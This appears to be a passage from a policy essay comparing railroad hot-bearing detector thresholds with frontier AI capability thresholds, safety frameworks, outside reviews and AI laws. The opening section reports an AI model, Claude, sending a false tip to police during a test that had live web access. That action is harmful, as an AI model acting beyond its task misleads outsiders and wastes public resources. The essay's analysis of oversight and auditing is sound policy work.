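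The cause of the two-month delay determines which rail fault the case resembles. If software flagged the action in July and nobody read the flag, this was a lost signal, as at New Castle. If nobody examined the records of the test until September, it was more like a long gap between detectors. If staff knew earlier but took weeks to tell the police, the response was weak. The police complained about both the detection and the reporting, so more than one of these may apply. The police were also unlikely to call an AI company about a tip that their own spam filter had marked as spam.

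After investigating, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI imposed a similarly broad stop after the Hugging Face incident. Such a stop makes sense when a company doesn't yet know how many of its tests have the same fault. But some dangerous abilities depend on using the web, and tests without it may underestimate them. Realistic copies of websites can partly make up for the lost access.

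Anthropic's scaling policy sets deadlines for publishing risk reports but none for telling outside organisations that a model has acted on their systems. A 72-hour limit would be easy to adopt, since the company would only have to report what it knew so far. OpenAI took a step in this direction in September, when it disclosed six incidents and introduced an internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

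However, a reporting deadline starts only when somebody notices the action, so it would not have shortened the time the false tip went undetected. To shorten that time, a company has to check the records of its test runs on a fixed schedule, including those of small models that nobody considers dangerous. Weekly checks would find a false tip within days, if the reviewer recognised it.

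## The conflict of interest when operators choose their own triggers

The executives who respond to a capability alarm also help choose its threshold, and their company loses money when the alarm goes off. Railroads are in the same position. The operator pays for most of the delay a false alarm causes, while much of the harm from a miss falls on other people. This can distort a threshold even if everyone is honest.

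### How honest people arrive at a lenient threshold

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a railroad loses $10,000 whenever it stops a train over a bearing that turns out to be fine, and that a derailment does $10 million of damage. The railroad pays $2 million of this, and taxpayers and the railroad's neighbours and customers bear the rest. By the cost rule used earlier for misuse flags, stopping a train is worthwhile when the chance of a derailment is above 0.1% if everyone's losses count. If the railroad counts only its own losses, that threshold rises to 0.5%.

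Suppose also that the chance of a derailment is 0.1% when a bearing is 110°F hotter than the air, and doubles with every further 20°F. The best threshold for everyone is then 110°F, while the best threshold for the railroad is about 156°F. An engineer could choose the wrong threshold without anyone lying, because the finance department would say that a derailment costs $2 million, which is correct for the company, and the engineer would base the calculation on that figure.

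If 10,000 bearings a year reach temperatures between the two alarm thresholds, and 20 of them would cause a derailment, the lower threshold costs about $100 million in stops and prevents $200 million of damage. But the railroad would bear only $40 million of that damage, so it would lose about $60 million a year by choosing the better threshold.

More generally, if the operator pays a share *a* of the cost of a false alarm and a share *b* of the cost of a miss, it acts when the odds of danger reach *a* ÷ *b* times the right threshold. In the example, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.2, so the railroad waits until the odds are five times the right threshold.

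An operator is too strict when it bears a smaller share of the harm from false alarms than of the harm from misses. This can happen with misuse classifiers, because customers bear much of the harm from a wrongly blocked answer, while a government may punish the company for a miss. The conflict of interest is most likely to make an operator lenient when a false alarm delays its own product and a miss hurts strangers, as with capability thresholds.

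Lawsuits and fines make a disaster more expensive for the developer responsible, but a company can't lose more than it owns, so it will never bear the full cost of a disaster that kills thousands of people. The fines for breaking a safety framework are small. Under California's SB 53, a developer that violates its own framework faces at most $1 million per violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

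An operator also hears about false alarms much more often than about misses. Every unnecessary stop delays a train and annoys a dispatcher, while a threshold that is too high may do no visible harm for years. A manager who adjusts the threshold in response to complaints will tend to raise it.

### What the railroads chose

At the time of the East Palestine investigation, the six large US railroads used alarm levels from 136 to 200°F above the air temperature, with Norfolk Southern at the top of the range. A bearing 150°F above the air temperature could therefore stop a train on one railroad but not on another, even though freight cars regularly move between railroads. The railroads also spaced their detectors differently.

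Some of this variation may have been reasonable. A railroad with closely spaced detectors can justify a higher threshold under the lead-time rule, and the companies also had different rules for rising temperatures. But no federal rule required a railroad to show that its threshold was based on its detector spacing and failure record.

The rail industry's common definition of an overheated bearing was written to settle who pays for repairs. Railroads haul many cars that belong to other companies, and when a railroad replaces a bearing on one of them, both sides need to know whether the owner owes it money. A billing rule works best at a temperature where nobody disputes that the bearing is bad, but a safety threshold has to catch bearings while there is still some doubt. A railroad that replaced a bearing below the billing temperature might also have had to pay for the repair itself, which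 would give it another reason not to look for such bearings.

The industry's witness described thresholds as a balance between unsafe bearings and unnecessary stops. Every alarm involves such a balance, but where a company sets the threshold depends on whose losses it counts on each side. Unnecessary stops also burden the public, since a stopped train can block road crossings and a crew member has to walk along the track to inspect it.

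After the derailment, the railroads tightened their rules. Their trade association, the AAR, says it lowered the threshold for stopping and inspecting a train from 200°F to 170°F on July 1, 2023. That November, the railroads added a common rule for rising temperatures, based on an analysis of 150 algorithms that the largest carriers already used. Operators can evidently change their rules within months, and they had data that outsiders lacked. But at least one railroad had been running trains with an alarm level of 136°F, which suggests that the industry could have operated under a stricter standard than 170°F.

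### Anthropic's commitment to pause

The clearest AI case is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures to keep the risks acceptable. GovAI, which quotes the original wording, notes that version 3.0 removed the promise.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
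|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall short | Pause development and deployment | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors | The same, and "strongly consider pausing" in others |
| Protection against theft by states | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Threshold for AI research | Automates an entry-level researcher; a higher one for dramatic acceleration | Could fit two years of past AI progress into one | Could replace all research staff, or AI progress doubles in speed |
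| Regular reports on overall risk | Not required | Every three to six months | Every three to six months |

Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also gave several practical reasons. It had found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected, and the US government had turned toward competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards for more capable models also looked impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had written that its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but said this would undermine the policy's intent.

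Another reason is that, as GovAI describes it, the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because the declaration could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic reduced this incentive by making the consequences of a declaration less burdensome, but this also means that a declaration protects the public less. The change may have made the company more willing to declare, since in November 2026 it declared that it had met its threshold for AI research.

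In place of the pause commitment, Anthropic promised risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it describes as ambitious but not binding. It has met some of them. By April it had launched the unconventional security projects it had planned. In October it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biology classifiers, almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic itself set the target for that system, which was to match everything that participants in its bug bounty programme could find, and judged the result.

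In a later version, released in April, Anthropic made clear that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, which commits it to nothing. In another version later that month, it restricted its executives by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

Anthropic also clarified in April that doubling "the rate of progress" meant progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers. This threshold is harder to meet, because researchers who get twice as much done don't necessarily produce new capabilities twice as fast. The July revision, which ruled out steady progress, made it harder still. However, Anthropic counts a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed, which allows an earlier alarm. It relied on that wording for its November declaration. Version 3.4 was still in force in early December.

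### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic's old pause commitment always had exceptions. The first version of its policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless and clearly malicious developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version, it was enough that another developer had crossed, or was about to cross, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, though Anthropic would then have had to press the US government to regulate the risk. GovAI found this clause in a footnote, and reports that many people had taken the commitment as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

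Before version 3.0, Anthropic promised strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Now it promises weaker safeguards and will go further if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. One of its two commitments to delay applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a similar model can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The commitment therefore lapses if even one of these competitors is careless or has safeguards that Anthropic can't assess. Anthropic also promises to make a serious effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor introduces at comparable cost, but not necessarily to delay a model while it does so.

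Other developers keep a similar option. OpenAI's 2025 framework let it relax safeguards after a competitor's release, subject to conditions. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Publishing such a clause is more honest than making an absolute promise and breaking it. But the clause gives the least careful competitor some control over other developers' thresholds, and the company that wants to release a model decides whether the competitor has been careless enough to justify weaker safeguards.

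### Google's revision before Gemini 3 Pro

In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. The company revised its framework in September, and Google released a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November.

Under the earlier version, a model reached the biology threshold if it could give someone with few resources significant help that would substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties. The new version covers people with low to medium resources and refers to additional expected harm on a severe scale. Counting more people as possible attackers makes the threshold stricter, but "expected harm" lets Google consider how unlikely an attack is, which could make it looser. The same revision clearly tightened the rules for internal use.

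The new definition wasn't simply weaker than the old one. But Google made the change after one model had set off an alert, when the next was presumably already in development. An outsider can't tell from the two wordings which threshold Gemini 3 Pro would have reached first.

### How twelve frameworks scored

The best evidence on what developers have left to their own discretion comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, which scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* used 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives each company a score on every criterion, with supporting quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

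The last column of the table takes the best score that any company achieved on each criterion and combines them.

| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

The largest gap is in governance, which covers who makes decisions, who checks them and who can object. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Immature science can explain why nobody has a good test for a dangerous ability, but companies can fix their governance without any new science, including by assigning someone to check the people who run the tests.

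SaferAI also found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without clear justification, and that most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing. It suggests that the frameworks currently work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

The scores measure only what companies have written, so a careful company with a short document will score badly. They also depend more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is. Some of the scoring was subjective, and the standard came from an earlier paper whose lead author also worked on this one. A difference of a few points between two companies therefore means little, but these problems don't fully account for a median as low as 18%.

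Anthropic's 34% also predates version 3.0. The rewrite would probably lose points for the pause commitment and gain some for the regular risk reports.

### The case for letting operators decide

Operators know far more about their systems than anyone else, so a regulator who chose a threshold without their data would be guessing. The railroads had the temperature readings and the algorithms, and even the NTSB would not name a better threshold without more research. METR needed Anthropic to supply an unredacted risk report and extensive private data before it could judge how much AI was speeding up work at the company.

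Developers can also correct mistakes quickly. Anthropic published four revisions of its policy between April 2 and July 8, 2026, one of them partly because readers had pointed out unclear wording. A government might take years to change a rule, and companies would have to obey it in the meantime even if everyone knew it was wrong. If the rule were too strict, the public would lose useful products. A fixed legal threshold might also encourage companies to stop looking for danger below it.

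Outsiders may not be ready to choose the triggers instead. Anthropic calls external review of its risk reports an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. Operators also have some reason to be careful, since a catastrophe could destroy the company that caused it. Anthropic's November declaration shows that a company will sometimes rule against its apparent interest. However, METR had published a critical review five days earlier, and the declaration appeared in a securities filing, where misleading investors is illegal.

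### The case against

The operator knows the most about its own system, which is a good reason to make it supply the evidence. This is a weaker reason to let it make the final decision, because it also has the most to lose from an alarm.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how much can depend on the developer's judgement. The company's August 2026 risk report put the speed-up in AI progress below the threshold of a factor of two. The evaluator METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by then. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the risk report, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant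 researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

Reasonable people could interpret the 1.97 figure either way, so it matters who interprets it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed the line. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the private report.

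Anthropic also has an unusually large stake in where the threshold is set. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the core of the business plan in the company's securities filing is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Anthropic would therefore profit from something close to the activity the threshold is supposed to restrain, whereas a railroad doesn't profit from the hot bearings its alarms detect.

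The operator also controls what everyone else can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers, which is a sensible concern if faster AI progress is the danger. But the same redactions would also hide any weak reasoning, and readers have no way to tell whether they do.

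An earlier exchange suggests that outside criticism is useful even when the company makes the final decision. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low. Anthropic could lawfully have proceeded anyway, because nobody outside the company could reject the report.

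The ability to revise rules quickly is also a weakness when whoever revises them has an interest in the result. A company that can fix a bad threshold in a month can just as quickly change a good one that has become inconvenient, and it can usually describe that change as an improvement too.

### Telling an honest revision from moving the line

Four questions help distinguish the two: when the change came, whether it loosened or tightened the rule, what new evidence preceded it, and whether the old rule would have been triggered. No answer is proof by itself. A loosening is most suspicious when it comes shortly before the old rule would have hurt the company's interests and no new evidence suggests that the danger is smaller.

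The table applies the questions to four of Anthropic's changes.

| Change | Timing | Direction | New evidence | Would the old rule have been triggered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024: time between tests goes from three months to six | After a round of tests finished late | Looser | A year's experience of rushed tests | Yes, by three days |
| May 2025: security standard excludes more kinds of insider | The month the standard first applied to a model | Looser | An argument about likely attackers, but no new data | Unclear |
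| February 2026: pause commitment goes | Two weeks after a threshold became harder to rule out | Looser | Experience with ambiguous tests, rivals and politics | Not yet |
| May 2026: new definition for novel weapons | More than five months before the verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2 | Mixed | A revised view of what holds attackers back | Possibly |

The 2024 change looks honest. Anthropic had missed its own deadline by only three days and disclosed this itself. Its stated reason for the change, that frequent deadlines were crowding out better tests, is believable. The interval it chose may still be too long.

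The May 2025 change is harder to defend. Anthropic's standard for preventing model theft had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that large numbers of dangerous users were more likely to get access by bypassing its safeguards. This may be right, but Anthropic could have argued it a year earlier, when it would have looked less convenient.

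Anthropic's May 2026 change made the threshold stricter in one way, by lowering the scale of disaster it covers from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it. But the change also raised the level of help that counts. Under the February wording, a model only had to "significantly help" a team backed by experts, whereas now it has to take the place of a rare specialist. In November, graders estimated that specialist teams would need 15 working days to reproduce work done with Claude Mythos 5.2. That sounds like significant help, though the projects were harmless and the February wording also required a much worse weapon. The model might have been above the February threshold, but Anthropic judged it to be below the current one.

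On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher, but wrote that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the threshold and the requirement, and ended the company's pause commitment. The February 10 result probably didn't cause the change, since Anthropic must have started such a long rewrite well before then. It had also just voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of what the requirement called for. But a developer can usually see which threshold it is approaching, so it can change the rule without waiting for a test result.

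The evidence for the change was real, but most of it concerned how hard the promise was to keep. Competitors might not follow, the government was not helping, and the strongest security was not achievable. None of this is evidence that a model with a given ability is less dangerous than Anthropic had believed. By contrast, the company stopped treating self-copying as a trigger in 2024 because its view of the danger had changed. A company may have good reasons to abandon a promise that is too hard to keep, but it is then accepting more risk and should say so. Anthropic largely did this by publishing its reasoning, and GovAI quotes the policy's lead developer, Holden Karnofsky, calling the move away from implied unilateral pauses the biggest change in the new version.

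Defenders can fairly point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. GovAI initially reacted rather negatively, but came to prefer an honest account of the company's limits to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept. GovAI thought the other realistic choice was to leave the promise in place and then use the escape clause, which would have tempted the company to argue that each model added little risk.

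Critics also have a good case. GovAI itself warned that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may copy the loosening without the new reports. An actual pause would have been strong evidence to governments that the danger was serious, because the company would have given up so much by pausing. A report of high risk is much easier to ignore if the company carries on. GovAI also thought Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for others, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it releases its most capable models.

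Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared, having to pause while less careful rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen. That was less clear by November, when it declared that a threshold derived from the highest AI research threshold in its old policy had been met. The old policy also reserved protection against theft by states for its higher levels, so Anthropic might have had to show that it had such protection, pause, or invoke the escape clause. Or it might not have had to do anything, because the old threshold concerned what a particular model could do, while the November declaration rested on expectations about future models. A day before the declaration, Anthropic had written that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

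On balance, the February change was an open loosening, but Anthropic made it mainly because meeting the more demanding thresholds it could see ahead would be expensive. The company could resolve much of the remaining doubt by assessing its current models against version 2.2 and publishing the result.

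## Thresholds set by industry bodies, auditors and governments

If operators have too much at stake to set their own thresholds, an industry association, an independent auditor or a government regulator could set them instead. Since 2023, US railroads have let their trade association set some common thresholds, and a House committee has voted to give a federal regulator more control. AI laws mostly let developers choose their own thresholds, which they must then publish and follow.

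### What the railroads agreed among themselves

On March 8, 2023, less than five weeks after the East Palestine derailment, the large railroads promised to stop and inspect any train with a bearing more than 170°F hotter than the air. The Association of American Railroads' *Freight Railroads Announce Key Safety Measures in Drive to Zero Accidents* (2023) presented this as a new industry standard.

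Before the promise, Norfolk Southern's system alerted the monitoring desk at 170°F but signaled the crew to stop only above 200°F. Fortune (2023) reported that the company already used 170°F, while federal investigators put its alarm threshold at 200°F. Under the promise, a reading of 180°F now stops the train.

The dates conflict too. The Association of American Railroads' *Railroads to Review NTSB Findings, Consider Next Steps* gives July 1, 2023 as the day its rules lowered the threshold from 200°F to 170°F. The association's 2026 fact sheet, *Freight Rail Safety Actions Since East Palestine*, gives July 1, 2025 for the same change in Rule 36 of its field manual. There may have been two changes, since the first source describes when to stop a train and the second when a railroad must take a car out of service. But the association doesn't explain the difference, and one of the dates could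 be wrong.

Rule 36 now applies when a detector reads 170°F and someone confirms that the bearing is hotter than the others. It also covers a bearing that is 95°F hotter than its mate on the same axle, or one measured by hand at 200°F. The association wants confirmation because sound bearings can get very hot on a sunny day. The bearing at Salem would not have reached either detector limit.

A rule about rising temperatures had a better chance. The six largest railroads now all use a common algorithm for temperature trends alongside their own, and they have agreed to share its alerts. A bearing may start to warm on one company's track and fail on another's, so no railroad could have done this alone. Federal inspectors had found that railroads were missing trends because they didn't share detector data. But the fact sheet gives no formula, false-alarm rate or count of failures caught, so outsiders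 can't tell whether the algorithm would have reacted to a single jump like the one at Salem or waited for another reading.

### How far apart the detectors are

Published figures for detector spacing range from 15 to 40 miles, mostly because they measure different things. For three decades the large railroads kept detectors no more than 40 miles apart on "key routes", which carry particularly hazardous materials, but the actual spacing was usually much shorter. The Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Wayside Detector System Study* (2026) compares the old 40-mile maximum with the new target of a 15-mile average, which makes the improvement look larger than it was.

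The Office of Congressman Chris Deluzio's *Deluzio Statement on Advancing His ‘Railway Safety Act’ Through Must-Pass Transportation Bill* gives a third figure for current spacing, 25 miles, without citing a source. That figure may be an average over many lines that aren't key routes, or it may predate the roughly 1,000 detectors that the railroads promised to add in 2023. At the $200,000 to $350,000 per site that vendors quoted to Minnesota, those detectors would cost $200 million to $350 million.

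Outsiders can't easily settle the question. Minnesota's legislature ordered the study, which cost about $250,000, and the state asked the railroads where their detectors were and how well they worked. The railroads withheld the details, calling them sensitive for safety and security. They may be justified in keeping exact locations secret, but a state needs to know the average and longest gaps between detectors on each route to judge the risk, and those figures would reveal much less.

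### Federal advice and state rules

The Federal Railroad Administration issued an advisory on hot bearing detectors in March 2023 and has supplemented it twice. The second supplement, *Safety Advisory 2023-01* (2024), asked railroads to review their thresholds in light of recent derailments and to staff their monitoring desks at all hours, with backup when someone steps away. That advice fits what went wrong at Salem, but it is not legally binding and contains no temperature threshold.

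The agency suspected that overheated bearings had caused five recent accidents, and thought better decisions or analysis might have prevented at least three. The rate of bearing accidents had stayed roughly constant even though railroads reported using more detectors. This suggests that adding detectors isn't enough if railroads respond badly to the readings, though the rate might have risen without the extra detectors.

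An advisory committee of railroads, suppliers and unions began work on detectors in April 2023. The agency expected the committee to finish by the end of 2024 and thought it might recommend new regulations. By March 2026 the committee's work was on hold, according to the Minnesota Department of Transportation.

States have limited room to act in the meantime. In 2000 a federal court upheld California's requirement for detectors every 30 miles, and Ohio has since passed its own detector law, which no court had tested by late 2025. A later federal rule on spacing could override a stricter state rule unless the state proves, among other things, that a local hazard makes its rule necessary. A lenient national rule could leave some places with less protection than they have now.

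### The Railway Safety Act of 2026

In May 2026 the House transportation committee voted 54–11 to add the Railway Safety Act to a large transportation bill. The text, *Amendment Offered by Mr. Nehls of Texas* (Nehls, 2026), would require large railroads to submit detector plans for the Secretary of Transportation to approve or reject.

The plans would have to space detectors an average of 15 miles apart on main lines, or 20 miles where the railroad also has acoustic detectors, which pick up the sound of failing bearings. This covers more track than the railroads' promise about key routes. But it is looser on lines with acoustic detectors, because the railroads had promised a maximum of 20 miles where practical and the bill requires only an average. The 15-mile average has the same weakness, since the last two gaps before East Palestine met that average. A separate rule requires a detector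 at least 10 miles before a train enters an urban area of 75,000 people or more, but East Palestine is far smaller.

The bill contains no temperature threshold. The Secretary would first study existing thresholds and trend algorithms, as the NTSB had recommended, and then set thresholds and the responses to them "to the extent necessary". That wording would allow the Secretary to let the railroads set the thresholds themselves.

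A more promising provision would judge a detector system by whether it finds defects before they become likely to cause an accident. The Secretary would have to update this performance standard at least every five years. A railroad could set higher temperature thresholds if it placed detectors closer together, or lower thresholds if it placed them farther apart, but it would have to show that the combination works. Norfolk Southern's system would have had trouble meeting such a standard in 2023, when it measured a burning bearing but did not stop the train.

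The bill would also allow fines when a railroad doesn't respond as its plan requires, or has an accident on a route where it isn't following the plan. The first kind of fine could have helped at Elliston, but only if the plan had prohibited running a train at full speed with a confirmed hot bearing.

Railroads would have to keep records about their detector networks for at least five years, but those records would not include data on individual alerts. This omission could undermine the other requirements, because finding out whether 150°F would be a better threshold than 170°F requires that data, along with what mechanics found when they inspected each bearing. The Secretary could still ask for some of this information under a separate requirement to report how well the detectors work.

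The railroads oppose the Act. FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included* quotes their association's president, Ian Jefferies, who argued that it would raise costs "with no proven safety benefit" and that 2025 was the safest year on record by several measures. He credited private investment and innovation for that record, "not static federal mandates". His objection to static rules has some force against the Act's two-person crew requirement, but much less against the detector section, which lets a railroad propose an alternative to the spacing rules if it is at least as safe. The 2025 safety record is also only partly relevant, because a low overall accident rate doesn't show that the bearing thresholds are right.

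The Act had not become law by early December 2026. President Trump endorsed it, and in July the Transportation Secretary asked the Senate to attach it either to the full transportation bill or to a temporary extension of current law. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs one of the committees involved, leaned against adding it to an extension (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026, *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language to any highway bill extension*). On September 2, Trump signed a stopgap that extended existing transportation policy (Jeans-Gail, 2026, *Capitol Hill Passenger Rail News Roundup*).

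After the November elections, Davis (2026) wrote in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that the full House had never debated or voted on the larger bill and was unlikely to do so before the new Congress. Bills lapse when a new Congress begins, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the Act. Its prospects may have improved, though. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is preparing to lead the Commerce Committee, called it "absolutely" a priority, according to *Rail safety legislation within reach for Senate Democrats* (Datoc and Sivak, 2026).

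Even if Congress passed the Act early in 2027, the Secretary would have two years to issue the rule and the railroads another three to carry out their plans. The new system might not be complete until 2032, nine years after the derailment.

### What AI laws require

California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules for the most powerful AI models, but none of these rules specifies a test result at which a developer must stop.

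| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the capability threshold | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
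| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | AI Act duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These figures determine who has to comply, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular model is dangerous. The law also defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Its casualty threshold is far below the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But the law leaves developers to decide how likely such an incident has to be before they act, and which test results would indicate that likelihood.

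New York came closer to setting a legal threshold. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Unreasonable" would have been hard to apply, but a court or regulator would have made the final decision on what it meant. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's.

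The EU code for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they meet their binding duties under the AI Act. Developers who sign it must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model hasn't reached, and explain when they would consider the risk acceptable. They must also use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, a power that neither state law provides.

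For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. A company could treat the California fine as a minor expense if delaying a release would cost more.

When a law requires a company to follow its own document, any ambiguity in the document makes it unclear what the law requires. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about what OpenAI's framework meant, because California had no standard of its own to apply. Such a law can even discourage clear thresholds, because a developer can plainly break a promise to stop at a score of 60 but can almost never break a promise to "consider appropriate measures". The EU partly counters this by requiring measurable tiers, but a developer can still choose lenient ones.

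The reporting rules cover a narrow range of incidents. Under the EU code, for example, a developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police hurt nobody and would almost certainly not have qualified under any of the three. Regulators will therefore learn mostly about disasters and serious breaches, while the small failures that could help them improve a threshold go unreported. Railroads and airlines have systems for reporting close calls confidentially, and AI regulators could copy them.

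### Independent auditors

An auditor can check a developer's claims without waiting for an incident. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors secure access to information that companies don't publish. The auditors would verify the companies' safety and security claims and assess their practices against outside standards. The proposal has four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for all developers of frontier models and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

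METR already does part of this job by reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. But Anthropic still decides how much of the evidence METR can publish and makes the final decision.

Auditors would have their own conflict of interest if developers chose and paid them. Suppose four firms would each approve a borderline model 30% of the time, and their judgements are independent. A developer that can try all four has a 76% chance of getting approval, compared with 30% if it has to accept the first verdict. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the auditor, collecting the fee from the developer, and requiring that it receive every completed audit, whatever the result.

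### Amodei's plan for outside testing and blocked training

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a larger role for government. Developers of frontier models would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block training it considered too risky. Amodei also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposed a general pause.

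The power to block training would fix the main weakness of the state laws, which is that they mostly act on what a developer has already done. But a regulator can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so it would need an alarm based on forecasts from the planned computing power, the training method and results from smaller models. Forecasts of general ability may be good enough, but a specific ability can appear suddenly, as hacking did in the UK tests of OpenAI's models.

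The waiting period is easier to enforce because a regulator can check a date more easily than a judgement about danger. It would also give testers a fixed period to test the model while its influence on its successors was still limited. Someone would still have to decide which models count as "much stronger". If the developer decides, it can avoid the wait by releasing several small improvements that each fall below the limit. The regulator should therefore compare each model with the last one that went through a full wait.

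### A shared limit on ability

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

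Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word that could come next (strictly, every word or piece of a word). If it gave the words that actually came next the probabilities *p₁*, *p₂* and so on up to *pₙ*, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

A model that gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so developers would limit ability by agreeing not to go below a minimum perplexity without stronger safeguards.

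The measure has advantages as an alarm. It takes few resources to calculate, it changes smoothly, and developers can track it throughout training instead of waiting for a finished model. They can also often predict it from smaller training runs, and a regulator with the power to block training would need such predictions.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and that using it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks. It can make a model much better at breaking into networks without making it better at predicting text, so two models with the same perplexity could pose very different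 dangers.

A developer might easily game the limit by making its model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text while leaving its useful skills intact. The result also depends on which text the testers choose and whether that text was in the model's training data.

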